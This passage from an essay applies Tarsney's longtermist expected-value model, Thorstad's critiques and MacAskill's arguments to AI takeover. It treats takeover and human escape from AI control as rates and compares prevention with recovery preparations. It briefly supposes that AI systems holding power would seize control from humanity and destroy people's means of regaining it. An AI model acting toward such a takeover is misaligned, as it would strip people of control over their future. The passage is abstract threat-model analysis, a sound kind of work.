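Tarsney uses the same fading difference to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. Many longtermist projects try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Such a project is worthwhile only if that state is much better than the alternative and people can make it more likely. The state must also last, which Tarsney calls persistence, and the alternative must be one that would have lasted too, which is complement persistence. The project gains little if the alternative would soon have ended anyway. For an AI takeover, persistence means a low λ and complement persistence means a low μ.

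An "exogenous nullifying event" is any later event that wipes out the difference and whose probability does not depend on the project. Negative events put the world into the worse state, and positive events into the better one. Their combined rate, r, corresponds to λ + μ.

Tarsney's worked example is about whether an intelligent civilization exists at all, and does not concern AI control. A philanthropist with $1 million can spend it on public health in poor countries, which would yield about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in good health), or on reducing existential risk. If people eventually settle other stars, the expected value of reducing existential risk is

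p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n((t − tₗ)s)] × e^(−rt) dt,

where t is measured from 1,000 years in the future and the integral runs from 0 to the horizon T.

| Term | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | how much the money raises the chance that civilization survives the next 1,000 years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| vₑ | value produced on Earth each year | 6 billion life years |
| vₛ | value produced around each settled star each year | 300 million life years |
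| n | number of stars within a given distance of Earth | about 200 billion in the Milky Way |
| tₗ | start of settlement | 0 |
| s | speed of settlement | a tenth of the speed of light |
| T | end of the period | 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out |
| e^(−rt) | chance that no nullifying event has happened by time t | depends on r |

Tarsney sets p by assuming that all of humanity's work for 1,000 years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work. He considers the one-point assumption very pessimistic, and he chose most of the other values to be unfavourable to longtermism too.

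Settlers who set out at time tₗ and travel at speed s have reached a distance of (t − tₗ)s by time t, and the number of stars within that distance grows with the cube of time. The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all time is 6/r⁴, so cutting r tenfold raises the total value about 10,000-fold, as long as settlement within the Milky Way supplies most of it. Reducing existential risk beats public health if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or one event every 7,400 years.

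If people never leave the solar system, the star term disappears. Tarsney then ends the period after 500 million years, and the value is close to p × vₑ/r, which has the same form as v/(λ + μ). The threshold falls to about 0.000000012 per year. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth could exceed that by itself. But the threshold would be about 0.006 if p were increased to 10⁻¹⁰ and the yearly value on Earth were increased a hundredfold.

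Uncertainty about r favours the long-term project, because low rates contribute so much to its expected value. Suppose people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever settling the stars and, if they do, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is as low as 10⁻⁶. This one-in-a-million combination is enough to give the long-term project 47 times the expected value of public health.

### Applying the model to AI control

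Extinction and AI control would end in different ways. After extinction, a new species could evolve or aliens could arrive, and Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that the combined rate of such events is at most 10⁻⁶ per year. Nobody has a comparable upper limit for μ, the rate of escape from AI control. If μ were above 0.000135 per year, r would exceed the threshold however secure human control was.

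The terms vₑ and vₛ would also change, because they would measure the difference in value between a human civilization and an AI one. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill points out that preventing a takeover is good in the long term only if the AI civilization would be worse. If it would be better, preventing the takeover would do long-term harm. If both terms were a tenth of Tarsney's values, the threshold with space settlement would fall only from 0.000135 to about 0.000076, because the total depends so strongly on r. Without settlement there would be no threshold, because even if r were zero, the project would have only 0.6 times the expected value of public health.

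In Tarsney's model, a positive event also closes the gap completely, so that a civilization restored after a million years has as many stars as one that never fell. People who escaped AI control might take over the AI systems' settlements or get back only a damaged Earth. In the second case, some of the loss would outlast AI control, and prevention would be worth more than the model implies.

With Tarsney's other values unchanged, raising μ from zero to 10⁻⁶ lowers the value of the long-term project by about 0.4% if λ is 0.001, and by a factor of nearly 10,000 if λ is 10⁻⁸. Even after the larger reduction, the project has about 46 million times the expected value of public health. The choice of model can therefore greatly change the estimate without changing the decision.

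The choice of model could still affect priorities among long-term projects. Tarsney suggests that preventing existential catastrophes may be worth more than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can undo such reforms more easily. By the same reasoning, if people could escape AI control but nothing could reverse extinction, preventing a takeover that would kill everyone would be worth more than preventing one that people would survive.

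### The effect of later risks

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates often neglect the dangers civilization would face after surviving the present one. One example is Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, since Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over a billion years. Thorstad replies that this figure holds only if the cut applies to the cumulative risk over all ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be about two in a million, but many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

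The formula v/(λ + μ) avoids this mistake because λ includes the risk of later takeovers. If λ is 0.001, cutting this century's chance of a takeover by one percentage point is worth about ten years of human control in place of AI control. Someone who assumed that human control would then last 500 million years would calculate a value of five million years.

Thorstad also criticizes estimates that consider one risk in isolation. In one such estimate, preventing biological catastrophes saves a year of life for at most $5. The cost rises to between $250 and $1,000 if humanity faces a total existential risk of 20% per century and the spending reduces only this century's biological risk.

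Other risks also make the escape rate less important. If another catastrophe would end civilization at rate δ no matter who is in control, the value of prevention is v/(λ + μ + δ). With an assumed δ of 10⁻⁴ and a λ of 10⁻⁸, raising μ from zero to 10⁻⁶ lowers this value by only 1%.

*High risk, low reward*, which Thorstad also published in 2023, concludes that people who expect high risk in later centuries should usually put less value on reducing risk in this one. The main exception is a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but soon falls. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human existence, but only a tenth of a century if the 20% risk lasts fifty centuries. Thorstad doubts the usual arguments that risk will fall so far, but sets aside the possibility that AI could cause such a fall.

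Both of Thorstad's papers count every existential catastrophe as extinction, with no recovery. His rerun of Tarsney's model also rules out positive events, which makes the worse state absorbing. In this version, settlers spend 1,000 years developing each planet before moving on, which slows expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The threshold for r then falls from 0.000135 to 0.0000145.

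*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions the assumption of high long-run risk. It quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years. Even a small chance of a secure future makes the choice of model important. If λ has a 99% chance of being 0.001 and a 1% chance of being 10⁻⁸, preventing a takeover is worth about a million years on average when μ is zero, but only 11,000 when μ is 10⁻⁶.

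### Do the effects wash out?

Some critics of longtermism say that the effects of present actions "wash out" over time, with the one exception of extinction. The formula e^(−(λ + μ)t) describes washing out at a constant rate, so the disagreement is about how large the rates are and whether they stay constant. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, a forum post, explains that many longtermist proposals try to steer the world towards or away from states that tend to persist. Supporters of these proposals need to show that such a state would last, but do not have to predict everything that happens in it.

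In Forethought's paper, MacAskill replies that AI could remove many causes of past change, such as the deaths of rulers. He adds that critics who make an exception for extinction cannot extend it to AI takeover, because a takeover would probably leave a civilization behind. If nobody can predict which civilizations will be better, nobody can know that preventing a takeover helps in the long term.

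He also doubts that extinction is a clear exception. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually. He puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%, even if intelligent life never evolved on Earth again. In Tarsney's terms, extinction has positive nullifying events too.

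If the rates fall fast enough, the difference never disappears completely. In the earlier falling-rate example, the escape rate added up to 0.5 over all future time. If the takeover rate after a successful prevention also added up to 0.5, the chance that neither event ever happened would be e^(−1), or 37%. That share of the original difference would last forever, and the value of prevention would keep growing with the horizon. Neither the absorbing model nor the constant-rate metastable model describes this case, because λ and μ both change.

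### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Tarsney worries that the case for long-term projects may depend on fanaticism, a willingness to let tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine one's choices. One test is to remove the best and worst outcomes of each option, a little at a time, until the ranking changes. The long-term project's advantage might depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less under pessimistic assumptions, or about 10⁻⁸ under more optimistic ones. Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement for expected value that specifies which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

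The possibility that AI control is absorbing can raise the same problem. Suppose that λ is 10⁻¹² and that μ is almost certainly 10⁻⁶, with a one in a million chance of being zero. That chance accounts for half of the expected value of preventing a takeover. Ignoring it would halve the estimate to about a million years, which would still justify prevention.

### Decisions over the next few decades

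Most present decisions about prevention would be the same under either model. The escape rate doesn't affect the chance that a takeover happens in the next 50 years, and it hardly affects the value of prevention over that period. With λ at 0.001, raising μ from zero to 10⁻⁶ lowers that value by less than 0.003%.

The choice of model affects whether it is worth preparing for recovery, for example by preserving records of how to run power grids and governments without AI. Such preparations cannot help people regain control in the absorbing model, but they have value in the metastable model if they raise μ.

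As an illustration, assume a 10% chance of a takeover in the near future, an escape rate of 10⁻⁶, and no later takeovers. The table compares doubling the escape rate with cutting the chance of the takeover from 10% to 9%:

| Horizon | Expected years of human control gained by doubling μ | Expected years gained by cutting the takeover chance by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0005 | 1 |
| 10,000 years | 5 | 99.5 |
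| 1 million years | 20,000 | 6,300 |

Over a century, prevention gains about 2,000 times as much as doubling the escape rate, but over a million years, doubling the escape rate gains more. Nobody knows whether people could double it or what that would cost, and AI systems in power might find and destroy whatever people had prepared.

Preparations would be worth more if a new AI regime were weak at first, as in the falling-rate example, where people have a 39.3% chance of ever escaping. Doubling the escape rate for the first ten years would raise this chance to 44.6%, but doubling it for ten years a century later would raise it only to 40.1%. Preparations that worked immediately after a takeover could therefore matter even to people alive today. Anyone using an absorbing model to decide whether to fund them would always reject them, because escape is impossible in such a model.
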